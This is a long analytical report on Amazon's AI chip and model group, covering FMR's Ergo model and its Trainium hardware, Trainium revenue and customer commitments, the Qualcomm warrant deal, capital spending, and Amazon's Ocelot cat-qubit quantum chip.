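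Customers can't yet judge whether the speed is worth paying for. Amazon plans to announce the price of this mode, called Turbo, later, Millward reports. Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, argued at re:Invent that a fast, cheap model can make up for weaker answers by trying again. That works if the agent can tell when it has failed, for example by running a program's tests, and if several attempts cost less than one by a better model, which customers can't check until Amazon announces the price.

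### Signs of Trainium in Ergo's design

Amazon put Trainium3 systems on general sale in early December 2025, just before FMR began building the infrastructure to train Ergo. FMR could therefore adapt its model to suit Trainium3, but it was too late to change the chip's design.

Squared ReLU, the simple function inside Ergo's experts, is the design choice most likely to have been made with hardware in mind. Xie and colleagues say its main benefit is making the system run faster. It needs one fewer table of parameters and lets programmers combine several steps into one. Nvidia's Nemotron models also use it, contrary to the team's claim that no other open frontier model does, so the advantage isn't specific to Trainium.

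Ergo's other features suit GPUs equally well. The tables in its experts measure 8,192 by 4,096, which divides evenly into Trainium3's grid of 128 by 128 cells, but models trained on GPUs often have such dimensions too. Attention runs 64 searches of the earlier text at once, and each group of eight shares one set of stored data, which cuts the KV cache to an eighth of its size on any chip. Ergo uses the same 4-bit format as Kimi K3, MXFP4.

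Xie and colleagues call the architecture "very conservative", with no innovations from after January 2025, and praise FMR for concentrating on its data. That was a sensible way to build a first model quickly. But a conservative design also makes it less likely that Annapurna's advice changed the model much.

The published evidence shows just as little sign that FMR influenced the chips. Trainium4's coding method depends on what a model's weights look like, so it would have been a natural joint project. But Annapurna's paper on the method left out mixtures of experts, the kind of model FMR was building. The two teams may still have worked on it together in private.

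### The hardware that trained Ergo

Ergo's main training ran on GPUs, and even in post-training Trainium was only part of what Herrera describes as a mix of accelerators.

The strongest evidence against the case for the new group is that the main training run of FMR's first model did not benefit from Amazon's cheaper in-house chips. DeSantis had argued early in the year that these chips would let Amazon train more for the same money. Trainium could handle large training runs. Anthropic was already using Trainium2 to train its next generation of Claude models in November 2024, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). But Anthropic's engineers had written their own low-level programs for the chip, and a new team with 11 months to build its training system had good reason to choose Nvidia's more mature software.

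Post-training was an easier place to start. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at each task. Generating those attempts is inference, which Trainium does well. DeSantis expects inference, including this kind, to account for most AI computing. Trainium can also train models, so a team can move chips between generating attempts and training as its needs change.

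FMR's next model will be a fairer test of whether Trainium saves money. If the team does the main training on Trainium and reports the cost, outsiders will be able to check the saving.

### AI agents in chip design

AI models can also do some of the engineers' work in designing chips. The AI agents that made a Trainium4 training circuit 30 per cent more energy-efficient ran hundreds of experiments in parallel, according to Zhidongxi. Formal verification, which checks mathematically that a circuit does what it should, eliminated designs that would give wrong results. Design software then simulated the speed and power use of the rest, and in each round the agents used what they had learned in earlier ones. Such work now takes days instead of months.

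Circuit design suits agents because software can check every attempt. An agent's bad proposals do little harm if the software reliably rejects them. Choosing a chip's overall plan is much harder to automate because it depends on a guess about what models will look like in three years, which nobody can fully test.

Zhidongxi calls the agents' work a key reason for Trainium4's higher performance target, but it can't be the only one. The target rose by 67 per cent, and even if every circuit on the chip had become 30 per cent more efficient, the chip could do only about 30 per cent more computing for the same power. Trainium4 also has dozens of other optimizations. In one of them, hardware converts numbers to compact formats, a job that software does on some chips.

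The agents are a real example of AI improving a chip, but they don't depend on Amazon's reorganization. A chip team needs a capable model and good design tools, and it can buy both. Nvidia also uses agents in its chip engineering (Burt, 2026, *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents*). Synopsys, which sells chip design software across the industry, agreed in October to run agents on Bedrock (Martindale, 2026, *Amazon and Synopsys ink multi-year billion-dollar deal in multi-year IP agreement*). However, FMR's tests of Ergo include chip design tasks, so Annapurna may eventually get a model that is unusually good at its work.

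### Joint design without a shared organization

DeSantis did not name the "leading AI customers" who helped shape Trainium, but Anthropic, a separate company from Amazon, is almost certainly one of them. It was training on Trainium2 a year before the reorganization, and Amazon listed it among Trainium's customers when Trainium3 went on sale. Amazon also runs Claude on Project Rainier, its huge cluster of Trainium chips.

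Nearly all the chips predate the new group as well. Amazon launched Inferentia in 2019 and Trainium in 2020, and unveiled Trainium2 in 2023, according to Fortune (2025). It published its first targets for Trainium4 two weeks before Jassy's memo. Trainium3SR appeared a year after the memo, but chips take years to develop, so Annapurna probably started on it before FMR was part of the same organization.

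By 2024, Amazon was also designing its chips, servers and data centres as one operation, according to Slashdot's *How Amazon's Secret Weapon in Chip Design is Amazon*, which cites an IEEE Spectrum article. Those teams were all in AWS then, but Jassy's reorganization later separated the chip designers from the people who run the data centres.

An in-house team still has the advantage of being able to share its plans more openly. Anthropic competes with Amazon's own models and may not want to reveal what it plans to build in three years, while FMR has no such reason to hold back. But FMR's plans are useful to Annapurna only if they show where the best models are going. Anthropic's models are still well ahead of Ergo, so for now the chip designers can probably learn more from Anthropic.

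## Who buys the chips, and what the business earns

Anthropic and OpenAI have made the largest known commitments to use Trainium, but neither has bought a chip from Amazon. Like other customers, they pay AWS for computing time on chips that Amazon owns and runs. Some customers use Trainium without choosing it, because Bedrock runs most of its inference there, according to Jassy's April 2026 letter to shareholders.

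AWS pays for a server up front and earns the money back over several years. Jassy told investors on a 30 July call that servers and networking equipment take a little less than three years on average to break even, according to Statementdog's transcript, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The equipment lasts at least five or six years, and most contracts for AI capacity now run for at least five. For example, a server that cost $100,000 and brought in $36,000 a year after running costs would break even after about two years and nine months, and after five years it would have brought in $80,000 more than it cost. Data centres take longer to pay off. AWS starts spending on a building about two years before the servers go in, but can then use it for more than 30 years.

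Amazon pays less for each server when it uses its own chips. Jassy expects Trainium to save tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending once Amazon uses it at scale, and to give Amazon an operating margin on inference several percentage points higher than other companies' chips would. Customers get some of the savings. Amazon estimates that they saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter by using Graviton and Trainium, according to 鲍 (Bao, 2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

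Amazon doesn't publish a profit figure for its chips alone. The closest figure is for AWS as a whole, which made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Amazon, 2026).

### What annualized revenue counts

Amazon reports its chip revenue as an annual run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. For AWS, it multiplies the latest quarter's sales by four, and it presumably does the same for chips, so $6.25 billion in a quarter would give a run rate of $25 billion. A fast-growing business will have taken in much less than its run rate over the past twelve months.

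The figure covers Graviton, Trainium and Nitro, and Jassy wrote in April that Amazon earned money from them only through EC2. SiliconANGLE (2026) interpreted the figure as revenue from cloud servers that run on Amazon's chips. If so, it also includes what customers pay for the memory, electricity and buildings the chips need, so it isn't comparable with the sales of a company like Nvidia.

Nitro makes the $20 billion figure harder to interpret. Every EC2 server has a Nitro chip, including those with Nvidia GPUs, so counting the full rent of these servers would mean counting all of EC2. The total would almost certainly be far more than $20 billion, since AWS's total sales were running at about $150 billion a year. Amazon must therefore credit Nitro with only part of the rent, or none, but it hasn't published the rule it uses.

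Amazon also uses the chips itself. For example, FMR did some of Ergo's post-training on Trainium. Jassy has not said whether the run rate includes such work, but it probably doesn't, because money earned through EC2 suggests payments from customers.

Jassy thought the chips would bring in $50 billion a year as a stand-alone business. Internal use matters more for this figure because AWS would be by far the biggest buyer, so most of the money would be payments from one part of Amazon to another. The figure is also higher because a sale brings in a chip's full price at once, while rent arrives over five or six years.

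### From late 2025 to the latest figure

Amazon has changed what it counts, as the table shows.

| Date | Chips covered | Amazon's figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Trainium2 | A "multibillion-dollar business", up 150 per cent in a quarter |
| February 2026 | Graviton and Trainium | More than $10 billion a year |
| April 2026 | Graviton, Trainium and Nitro | More than $20 billion a year |
| July 2026 | The chips business | More than $25 billion a year |

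The first row combines CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* (2025) with the growth rate in Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). The February figure comes from the next call, covered in Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

*AWS Trainium Chips Deliver 30-40% Better Performance* treats the April figure as double that of the fourth quarter of 2025. But Amazon added Nitro to the figure between those dates, so some of the increase may come from the wider definition. The rise of about 25 per cent from April to July is a better guide to growth, though both of those months' figures are minimums.

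Amazon did not give a higher figure in October. *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site JRJ (金融界), dates the $25 billion to the second quarter and says the business was still growing by at least 100 per cent a year in the third quarter.

Nvidia is still far larger. According to *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* (Ehsan, 2026), its data centre business took in $89 billion in one quarter, more than three times what Amazon's chips would bring in over a full year at their July pace. Nvidia's sales had also grown by 117 per cent in a year, so Amazon's growth, which it gives only as "triple-digit", does not show that it is taking business from Nvidia.

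### The OpenAI and Anthropic commitments

AI companies often measure large contracts in gigawatts, because a site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025. OpenAI's agreement for about 2 gigawatts of Trainium equals roughly half of what AWS added that year for all purposes.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Promised spending on AWS | $100 billion over 8 years, on top of an earlier $38 billion agreement | Reportedly more than $100 billion over 10 years |
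| Trainium capacity | About 2 gigawatts, starting in 2027 | Up to 5 gigawatts |
| Chips | Trainium3 and Trainium4 | Already uses more than 1 million Trainium2 chips |
| Amazon's investment in the company | $50 billion, of which $35 billion depends on conditions | $33 billion, by Stan's count |

OpenAI agreed to its terms in February 2026, when Amazon also announced an investment in OpenAI. Amazon was to pay $15 billion first and the remaining $35 billion in the following months, once OpenAI met certain conditions. The terms of Anthropic's commitment come from Ehsan, and the figures for its current chips and OpenAI's starting date come from JRJ.

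If the spending were spread evenly, the two commitments would bring AWS about $22.5 billion a year, nearly as much as the whole chip business would take in annually at July's pace. OpenAI's $100 billion also covers other AWS services, so not all of this will be chip revenue. The spending is also unlikely to be even. If Anthropic used 5 gigawatts for the full ten years, $100 billion would come to only $2 billion per gigawatt per year, compared with $6.25 billion for OpenAI. So Anthropic will probably either reach 5 gigawatts slowly, if at all, or spend much more than $100 billion.

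In the spring, Amazon said customers had committed more than $225 billion to Trainium, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). If that total included both commitments in full, they would make up nearly nine-tenths of it. In July, Jassy named many other Trainium customers, including Uber, Pinterest and several startups, but gave no amounts. By the third quarter, commitments to Trainium and Graviton together had grown more than twentyfold in a year, Bao reported.

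An analyst asked Jassy in July whether Amazon needed a leading model of its own. He replied that Amazon and AWS "can have a wildly successful business without its own Frontier model". He still wanted one, to give Amazon more control over costs, what the model is good at and how quickly it improves. The two biggest Trainium commitments come from companies whose models compete with Amazon's, which supports his view that the business can succeed without a frontier model of its own.

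### Does Amazon fund its own customers?

Amazon is investing up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which has promised to spend an additional $100 billion with AWS. Some of Amazon's money may come back as AWS revenue, which would make demand for Trainium look stronger than if OpenAI paid entirely from other sources. The same applies to Amazon's investment in Anthropic.

The investments also concentrate Amazon's risk. If OpenAI ran short of money, Amazon's shares in it would lose value at the same time as AWS lost the rent OpenAI pays for servers. Changes in the value of these companies already noticeably affect Amazon's profits. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on its Anthropic investments. That gain was the main reason Amazon's net income was lower a year later, even though its operating profit had risen by more than 60 per cent.

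In April Jassy defended the spending by writing that Amazon was not investing about $200 billion "on a hunch", because customers had already committed to a substantial part of the new AWS capacity. But the only contract he named was OpenAI's, the one most open to the objection. He has also defended working with companies that Amazon competes against as a long-standing practice, according to Shopifreaks' *Andy Jassy’s annual shareholder letter covers AI chips, drones, satellites, grocery*, but that answers a different complaint, about conflicts of interest.

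His July explanation of how AWS buys equipment is more convincing. AWS orders servers only a few months before it needs them, so it can stop ordering if customers disappear. This limits the possible loss but doesn't protect the money already spent on buildings and installed servers.

Amazon's investments are also too small to cover most of what OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend. Even the full $50 billion for OpenAI would be just over a third of the $138 billion in its two AWS agreements. Amazon's investment in Anthropic is at most a third of Anthropic's commitment. According to Jassy's letter, both companies reportedly had revenue approaching $30 billion a year by April. They could pay AWS $10 billion to $13 billion a year from that revenue, but they have other large bills, and Anthropic also buys Nvidia systems.

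The demand is therefore probably real, but contracts with companies Amazon has not invested in would be better evidence of how well Trainium competes. Amazon has not published the size of any such contract.

### Selling chips outside AWS

Amazon went from considering selling its chips to other companies to planning it in about seven months. In April, Jassy wrote that it was "quite possible" Amazon would sell racks of its chips. Bloomberg's *Amazon Is Considering Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* (2026) treated this as news because Amazon had only rented them out until then. In July, according to Chen's report in the Taiwanese newspaper DIGITIMES, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (2026), he said there was a "real chance" of selling Trainium to data centres that Amazon doesn't run. On 29 October he told investors that sales would start in late 2027 and that he expected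 "a very significant business".

Amazon hasn't named a buyer, price or quantity. Ehsan writes that Amazon didn't name a chip generation either, but Xie and colleagues report that Jassy meant Trainium3. By late 2027 that chip will be nearly two years old, and Trainium4 should be arriving in AWS's data centres. Amazon might then sell the older chip and only rent out the newer one, but it hasn't described such a plan.

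A buyer would probably get whole racks, as Jassy's letter suggests, and install them in its own data centre. It could then keep its data on site and stop paying rent, but it would have to supply the electricity, cooling and staff. It would also lose money whenever the chips sat idle, a risk that AWS otherwise shares.

Software should be less of an obstacle than it once was, because Amazon has published the code that lets existing PyTorch programs run on Trainium. Repairs may be a harder problem. Amazon has never sold AI servers and designed these racks for its own technicians, but buyers will expect spare parts and support.

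Selling chips rather than renting them out mainly changes when AWS gets the money. If Amazon sold the $100,000 server from the earlier example for $150,000, it would make $50,000 immediately, compared with $80,000 over five years of renting it out. Jassy described the same trade-off in October, saying that a rented chip can bring in more revenue and cash over its life. Customers who rent also tend to buy storage and other services from AWS. But Amazon is spending more cash than it takes in, so a quick sale is still attractive.

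Supply is the bigger constraint. Jassy said the makers of advanced chips all depend on one manufacturer, which gives each an allocation. Every Trainium chip Amazon sells is therefore one AWS can't rent out, and AWS already had $578 billion of contracted work to deliver. By April, customers had reserved nearly all of the available Trainium3 capacity. Jassy said Amazon would review the balance between selling and renting "probably every year", so outside sales could stay small even if many companies want the chips.

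Xie and colleagues think Amazon has a strong case for selling its chips because its rivals charge "huge markups". If a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, a competitor with an equally good chip at the same cost could charge $25,000, saving the buyer more than a third, and still make $15,000. Amazon's test results against Nvidia's GB300 suggest that Trainium3 is good enough per dollar to try this. But a large margin also gives Nvidia plenty of room to cut prices, and by late 2027 Amazon will be competing with Nvidia's newer chips.

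Xie and colleagues make the same case for Graviton. Two large AWS customers asked to take all of the Graviton capacity for 2026, and Amazon had to refuse. Jassy said only two companies have both a large cloud business and an AI chip good enough to sell to others. Amazon is one, and the other is presumably Google, which designs AI chips called TPUs.

### What Amazon still buys

Garman announced on 1 December 2026 that Amazon plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, and said AWS already had the world's largest fleet of them (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

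In October, Jassy said AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. At that pace it would install about 4.5 million in two years, and the new Nvidia GPUs would make up roughly 44 per cent of them. The share will be lower if AWS speeds up, and a count of chips doesn't measure how much work each one does. Still, Nvidia will clearly remain one of Amazon's main suppliers.

In September, Amazon also agreed to work with Qualcomm, best known for its phone chips, on custom inference chips and optical networking for AWS. Some headlines valued the deal at $4 billion (Hale, 2026, *Qualcomm signs $4 billion "multi-generational" data center and AI deal with AWS*) and other reports mentioned $60 billion, but neither figure is the price of a firm order.

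The $4 billion comes from warrants, which give Amazon the right to buy up to 25 million Qualcomm shares at $161.26 each. Amazon would pay Qualcomm about $4.03 billion if it bought all the shares, and would profit only if they were then worth more than $161.26 each. At $200 a share, the gain would be about $970 million.

Amazon would have to spend $60 billion on Qualcomm's products and services to reach the last purchase milestone for the warrants. CircleID's *Amazon Taps Qualcomm for AI Chips and Optical Data Center Networking*, citing Qualcomm's regulatory filing, reports that Amazon has not committed to spend that much. Amazon earned warrants for the first 3.75 million shares, 15 per cent of the total, by making initial purchase commitments of undisclosed value. It can earn the rest in stages through 2036, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Qualcomm inks AI chip, optical networking deal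 with Amazon*. The warrants work like a volume discount that Qualcomm pays in shares. As in Amazon's arrangement with OpenAI, the supplier gives its customer something of value and hopes to get it back in orders.

Amazon's reason for buying inference chips from Qualcomm is less obvious, since Annapurna designs its own. The agreement includes technology and manufacturing services as well as finished products, so Qualcomm may take on some of the work that Alchip did for Trainium3. Amazon may also want a second source of chips in case its own designs arrive late.

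Annapurna also buys parts of its designs from outside. In October, Amazon signed a multi-year agreement, which Martindale describes as a billion-dollar deal, to license design IP from Synopsys. Design IP means ready-made circuit designs, such as those that connect a chip to memory. Licensing them lets Annapurna's engineers concentrate on the parts that make Trainium different.

### Capital spending and the investors' verdict

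Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lasting assets in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. It announced a plan to spend about $200 billion with its fourth-quarter results, then raised the figure in July because memory chips had become more expensive. Most of the money goes to AWS, but the total also covers robots and satellites.

At July's pace, a year of chip revenue equals about 11 per cent of that spending. Even Jassy's hypothetical $50 billion would be less than a quarter. These percentages don't show whether the investment will pay off, because much of the money goes on Nvidia servers and on buildings that AWS will use for decades. The chips may matter more for the money they save than for the revenue they bring in. If Trainium eventually saves $20 billion a year, the low end of "tens of billions", that would equal about 9 per cent of the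 2026 budget.

Amazon may find it hard to stay within its $220 billion spending forecast. It spent $43.2 billion in the first quarter, $53.1 billion in the second and $75.9 billion in the third, or $172.2 billion in all. That leaves about $48 billion for the fourth quarter, more than a third less than it spent the quarter before. Amazon still kept the forecast in October and said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, according to Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*.

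The spending has exceeded the cash the business produces. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after paying for property and equipment, was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier. Jassy argues that this happens whenever AWS grows quickly, because Amazon pays for capacity long before customers do, and that it also happened in the first wave of cloud computing. He also says that profit margins on AI are improving faster than those of the older cloud business did at the same stage.

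Amazon's shares fell 4.25 per cent in regular trading on the day of its third-quarter results in October, then more than 7 per cent after hours, for a combined fall of about 11 per cent. The after-hours fall came even though AWS had just had its fastest growth in nearly five years, according to Bishop (2026), *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*.

Capital spending was only part of the reason. Earnings per share were $1.89, below the $1.96 that analysts expected, and Amazon gave a cautious forecast for the holiday season. But investors were also worried about how much cash Amazon was using up on AI, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in the Associated Press report *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Alphabet's shares plunged the same day, after it reported weaker growth than analysts expected and used up more cash.

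Investors may have to wait some time for an answer, because Jassy estimates that servers take just under three years to break even. At that rate, the servers AWS installed in the autumn of 2026 would break even in about the second half of 2029.

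## Amazon's quantum computer, and why it sits in the same group

Amazon's quantum hardware is still a research prototype, a small chip called Ocelot that the company announced in February 2025. It is much further from earning money than Amazon's servers, which pay for themselves in about three years. The team behind Ocelot works at the AWS Center for Quantum Computing at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and belonged to AWS until Jassy moved it to DeSantis's group in his memo.

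### Qubits and their errors

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both. Physicists describe this combination with two numbers, one for 0 and one for 1. Squaring the size of each number gives the probability of measuring that result. The numbers can be negative, so different paths through a calculation can cancel out, and a good quantum algorithm makes the paths to wrong answers cancel. Researchers know how to do this only for certain problems. DeSantis said in June 2026 that a quantum computer would be much better at solving "a very particular type of problem" and would not simply be a faster ordinary computer, according to Arise News' *Amazon Says Commercially Useful Quantum Computers Could Arrive Within Seven Years*.

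Qubits are prone to two kinds of error. A bit flip swaps the numbers for 0 and 1, while a phase flip changes the sign of the number for 1. Measuring a qubit right after a phase flip wouldn't reveal the error, because squaring removes the sign, but the error spoils the cancellation later in the calculation. According to Amazon, heat, vibration, Wi-Fi signals and cosmic rays can cause errors.

Known algorithms for chemistry, materials and code-breaking need trillions of operations without an error, and the best qubits fail about a billion times too often for that, according to estimates in *Hardware-efficient quantum error correction via concatenated bosonic qubits* (Putterman, Noh and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Ocelot that Nature published in 2025. Error rates have been halving about every two years. Oskar Painter, who leads Amazon's quantum hardware work, said in Caltech's *New Ocelot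 Chip Makes Strides in Quantum Computing* (2025) that closing the gap at that pace would take 70 years.

### Why one good qubit takes many bad ones

Instead of waiting for better qubits, engineers can combine many poor ones into a reliable one, called a logical qubit. The simplest method comes from ordinary computing. Suppose each bit has a 5 per cent chance of flipping. If a computer stores three copies and goes with the majority, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 0.7 per cent, and with five copies to about 0.1 per cent. Engineers call this a repetition code. The number of copies is its distance. A distance-3 code can correct one error, and a distance-5 code can correct two.

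Measuring a qubit destroys the combination it holds, so a quantum computer can't read its copies and take the majority value. Instead, it uses extra qubits, called ancillas, to check whether neighbouring qubits agree without revealing either one's value. If the third qubit in a row of five flips, it no longer agrees with either neighbour, and software can work out which qubit to correct.

More qubits also mean more places for errors to occur, so adding them helps only if each qubit's error rate is below a limit called the code's threshold.

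A repetition code corrects either bit flips or phase flips, but not both. The usual way to correct both is a surface code, which arranges the qubits in a square grid and checks for both kinds of error. A distance-5 surface code needs 25 data qubits and 24 ancillas, while a distance-5 repetition code needs only five data qubits and four ancillas. Amazon plans to make bit flips so rare that a repetition code is enough.

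### How a cat qubit works

Ocelot stores each data qubit in an oscillator, a strip of superconducting metal in which microwaves vibrate about 5 billion times a second. Two vibrations half a cycle apart, like two children swinging in opposite directions, stand for 0 and 1. The qubit can be in both states at once, so physicists call it a cat qubit, after Schrödinger's cat, which is alive and dead at the same time.

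Noise causes a bit flip if it pushes the vibration half a cycle out of step. This becomes less likely as the oscillator holds more photons (the smallest units of microwave energy), which make the vibration stronger. The average time between bit flips grows exponentially with the number of photons.

Phase flips get more common at the same time. An equal combination of 0 and 1 with a plus sign contains only even numbers of photons, and one with a minus sign contains only odd numbers, so losing a single photon turns one into the other. An oscillator with twice as many photons loses them twice as often, so phase flips increase in proportion to the number of photons.

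Adding photons to a cat qubit is worthwhile because it makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only linearly. With an average of two photons, Ocelot's cat qubits went more than a millisecond between bit flips and about 30 microseconds between phase flips.

Each oscillator also has a buffer circuit that keeps the vibration at the right strength. The buffer adds and removes photons in pairs, which doesn't change whether their number is even or odd, so it can steady the qubit without causing phase flips.

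The ancillas were a harder problem because they are transmons, a common type of superconducting qubit, and a transmon that loses energy during a check can cause a bit flip in the cat qubit beside it. A transmon normally uses its two lowest energy levels. Amazon's team used the lowest and the third-lowest, and tuned the circuit so that a transmon has nearly the same effect on the cat qubit after it falls from the third level to the second. The equipment can also detect the second level when it reads the transmon, so software can ignore that check. With an average of one photon, this more than halved the effective rate of wrong checks.

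### The Ocelot experiment

Ocelot has five cat qubits in a row, with an ancilla between each pair of neighbours. Putterman and colleagues ran the repetition code on all five, and on two sections of three cat qubits each. They repeated the code's error checks every 2.8 microseconds and measured how often the logical qubit had an error per cycle.

| | Distance 3 (two sections) | Distance 5 |
|---|---|---|
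| Cat qubits and ancillas | 3 and 2 | 5 and 4 |
| Logical bit flips per cycle, at 1 photon | About 2% | About 4% |
| Logical bit flips per cycle, at 4 photons | Below 0.5% | Below 1% |
| Photon number with the lowest overall error | About 1 | About 1.5 |
| Lowest overall error per cycle | 1.67% and 1.83% (average 1.75%) | 1.65% |

The longer code had more bit flips because it uses five cat qubits instead of three, and the repetition code doesn't correct bit flips. A bit flip in any one of the cat qubits ruins the logical qubit. But the longer code corrected phase flips better at every photon number the team tried, so it could run with more photons, which made bit flips rarer.

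Physics World reported the result as a fall from 1.75 to 1.65 per cent. The first figure is the average of the two smaller sections, and the second is for the five-qubit code. The better of the two sections had a figure of 1.67 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.04 points, so the experiment doesn't show that five cat qubits perform better than the better section of three.

If bit flips had been as common as phase flips, the longer code would have done worse, because the extra bit flips would have outweighed the phase flips it corrected. On Ocelot the two effects roughly cancelled. The phase-flip part of the code was clearly below its threshold, but probably not by much, because doubling the rate of phase flips in the cat qubits would make logical phase flips only about five times as common, compared with eight times in an ideal distance-5 code.

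The experiment doesn't show that Amazon can keep lowering the overall error by adding cat qubits. Each one adds bit flips, which would cancel out the benefit once there were enough cat qubits. The logical qubit was also far from useful. The overall figure is an average of the bit-flip and phase-flip rates, so the chance of either is about twice as high, or 3.3 per cent per cycle. At that rate the stored information lasts less than a tenth of a millisecond. Ocelot also only stored information and did no calculations with it.

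Most of the error came from the cat qubits, not from the ancillas or the checks. Putterman and colleagues expected to get the error close to 0.5 per cent with a cycle half as long and better buffer circuits, without longer-lived components. In more distant projections, a code of 11 cat qubits gets below 0.001 per cent. That would need oscillators that hold their photons about five times as long, and checks that cause almost no errors, which nobody yet knows how to build.

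### Where the 90 per cent comes from

Amazon said at the launch that Ocelot could cut the cost of error correction "by up to 90%". According to Caltech, Fernando Brandão, AWS's director of applied science, gave the same percentage for the reduction in additional qubits. Fortune (2025) reported Amazon's estimate as a five- to tenfold reduction, or 80 to 90%, so the advertised figure is the top of a range.

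Amazon's announcement doesn't include the calculation, but counting qubits gives a similar answer. The table compares the two codes at the same distance. "Additional" means every physical qubit beyond the first.

| Distance | Repetition code | Surface code | Saving in additional qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 qubits | 17 qubits | 75% |
| 5 | 9 qubits | 49 qubits | 83% |
| 9 | 17 qubits | 161 qubits | 90% |
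| 11 | 21 qubits | 241 qubits | 92% |

By this count, Ocelot saves 83 per cent and a somewhat larger version would save 90. The comparison favours the repetition code, because a surface code also corrects bit flips and the count leaves out Ocelot's five buffer circuits.

Amazon's own researchers have published a more cautious estimate. Errors in the transmons will always cause some bit flips in the cat qubits, so a plain repetition code can't become reliable enough for long calculations. In *Hybrid cat-transmon architecture for scalable, hardware-efficient quantum error correction*, Hann, Noh and colleagues (2024) propose a long, thin surface code that protects strongly against phase flips and lightly against bit flips. In their simulations, 100 cat qubits and 100 transmons bring the logical error rate below one in 10 billion. A square surface code made of ordinary qubits with the same physical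 error rate needs nearly 1,000 qubits to do the same.

That 80 per cent saving assumes that phase flips are at least 1,000 times as common as bit flips. On Ocelot, the ratio was about 27 when the team tested a cat qubit and an ancilla together at two photons. The thin code also needs a new type of operation between cat qubits and transmons, which Ocelot has used only in a rudimentary form.

The saving matters a lot if it holds for a whole computer. Amazon claims that a useful machine might need as few as 100,000 physical qubits instead of about a million, according to Capital Brief's *AWS debuts Ocelot chip to slash quantum error correction*. Painter thought chips built this way might cost a fifth as much as chips built with other approaches, and that Amazon would reach a practical quantum computer up to five years sooner, though he did not give the original date.

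### Rivals since Ocelot

Ocelot was still Amazon's entry in quantum computing in June 2026, sixteen months after its launch, according to Arise News. Other groups have since gone beyond storing a logical qubit.

*Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports calculations with logical qubits on a 107-qubit chip at the University of Science and Technology of China. The team moved logical states around the chip and carried out three basic operations, including one that links two logical qubits. Each logical qubit was a distance-3 surface code, which corrects only one error at a time. An ordinary computer can also simulate any calculation that uses only these three operations, so a useful machine needs at least one more. The experiment still got further with computation than Ocelot did, and it used the approach that Amazon considers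 too expensive.

IBM (2026) announced in July that it and the University of Chicago had encoded 70 logical qubits and finished a calculation in about 15 minutes that would take infeasibly long with the leading classical methods. The task was sampling, which means producing random results with a particular pattern. Sampling is a good way to show that a quantum computer can outperform ordinary ones, but it isn't a problem customers need solved. Comparing IBM's 70 logical qubits with Amazon's one also overstates IBM's lead, because the count is a poor measure of how well the code protects each qubit. Even so, IBM's machine can perform calculations, while Amazon has only published results for a quantum memory.

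Amazon's approach could still succeed. The argument for cat qubits has always been that they would make a full-scale quantum computer cheaper to build, not that they would win the early demonstrations. Testing that argument will require much larger chips.

Amazon is also backing another approach, which uses single atoms as qubits. In June 2026, AWS and QuEra, a Boston startup that builds such computers, announced plans for an error-correcting machine that AWS would offer through its cloud by 2028 (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing*). The machine, called Libra, is supposed to have hundreds of logical qubits and run more than a million operations, according to TechNews' *Amazon 攜手 QuEra 押注 2028 年，量子運算商用元年將提前到來？* (2026). AWS already rents out other companies' quantum computers through a service called Braket, so it can sell quantum computing whether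 or not Ocelot's successors work.

### Five to seven years

DeSantis gave Amazon's first public forecast for quantum computing two days after the QuEra announcement. He told CNBC on 17 June that the first "commercially useful small-scale" quantum computers would appear in five to seven years (2031 to 2033), as PYMNTS's *Amazon Exec Predicts Commercial Quantum Computers Could Launch in 2031* reported. He expected them to grow every year after that, much as ordinary chips have, and to be useful first in chemistry and materials science.

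The forecast was for the industry, and DeSantis did not promise that Amazon would build one of these machines. It can also be compatible with QuEra's date of 2028, although the two seem to clash, because a machine that runs a million operations falls far short of the trillions that Putterman and colleagues say the known algorithms need. Libra could therefore arrive on time and interest researchers for several years before any company made money from it.

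Other forecasts vary widely. Microsoft expects a commercially viable machine by 2029, and a Google executive said in March 2025 that practical applications might be five years away. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once called 15 years an early estimate but later softened this. The US Department of Energy wants a national facility capable of scientific breakthroughs by 2028, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Government Wants to Have a Useful Quantum Computer by 2028* (2026). DeSantis's estimate is later than most of the companies' dates, perhaps because he meant commercial use.

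Even seven years would be quick for Amazon's own hardware. Going from Ocelot's nine qubits to 100,000 by 2033 would require doubling the number about every seven months from the chip's launch. A small-scale machine might need fewer, but Amazon hasn't said how many.

### What quantum work shares with chips and models

In December 2026 DeSantis's title still included quantum computing. His hope that the chip team could help Amazon make quantum chips in large numbers has some basis. Ocelot consists of two stacked silicon chips, each about a centimetre square, bonded together, and Amazon makes it with processes borrowed from the microelectronics industry. Annapurna has long experience of getting complicated chips through design, packaging and testing on schedule.

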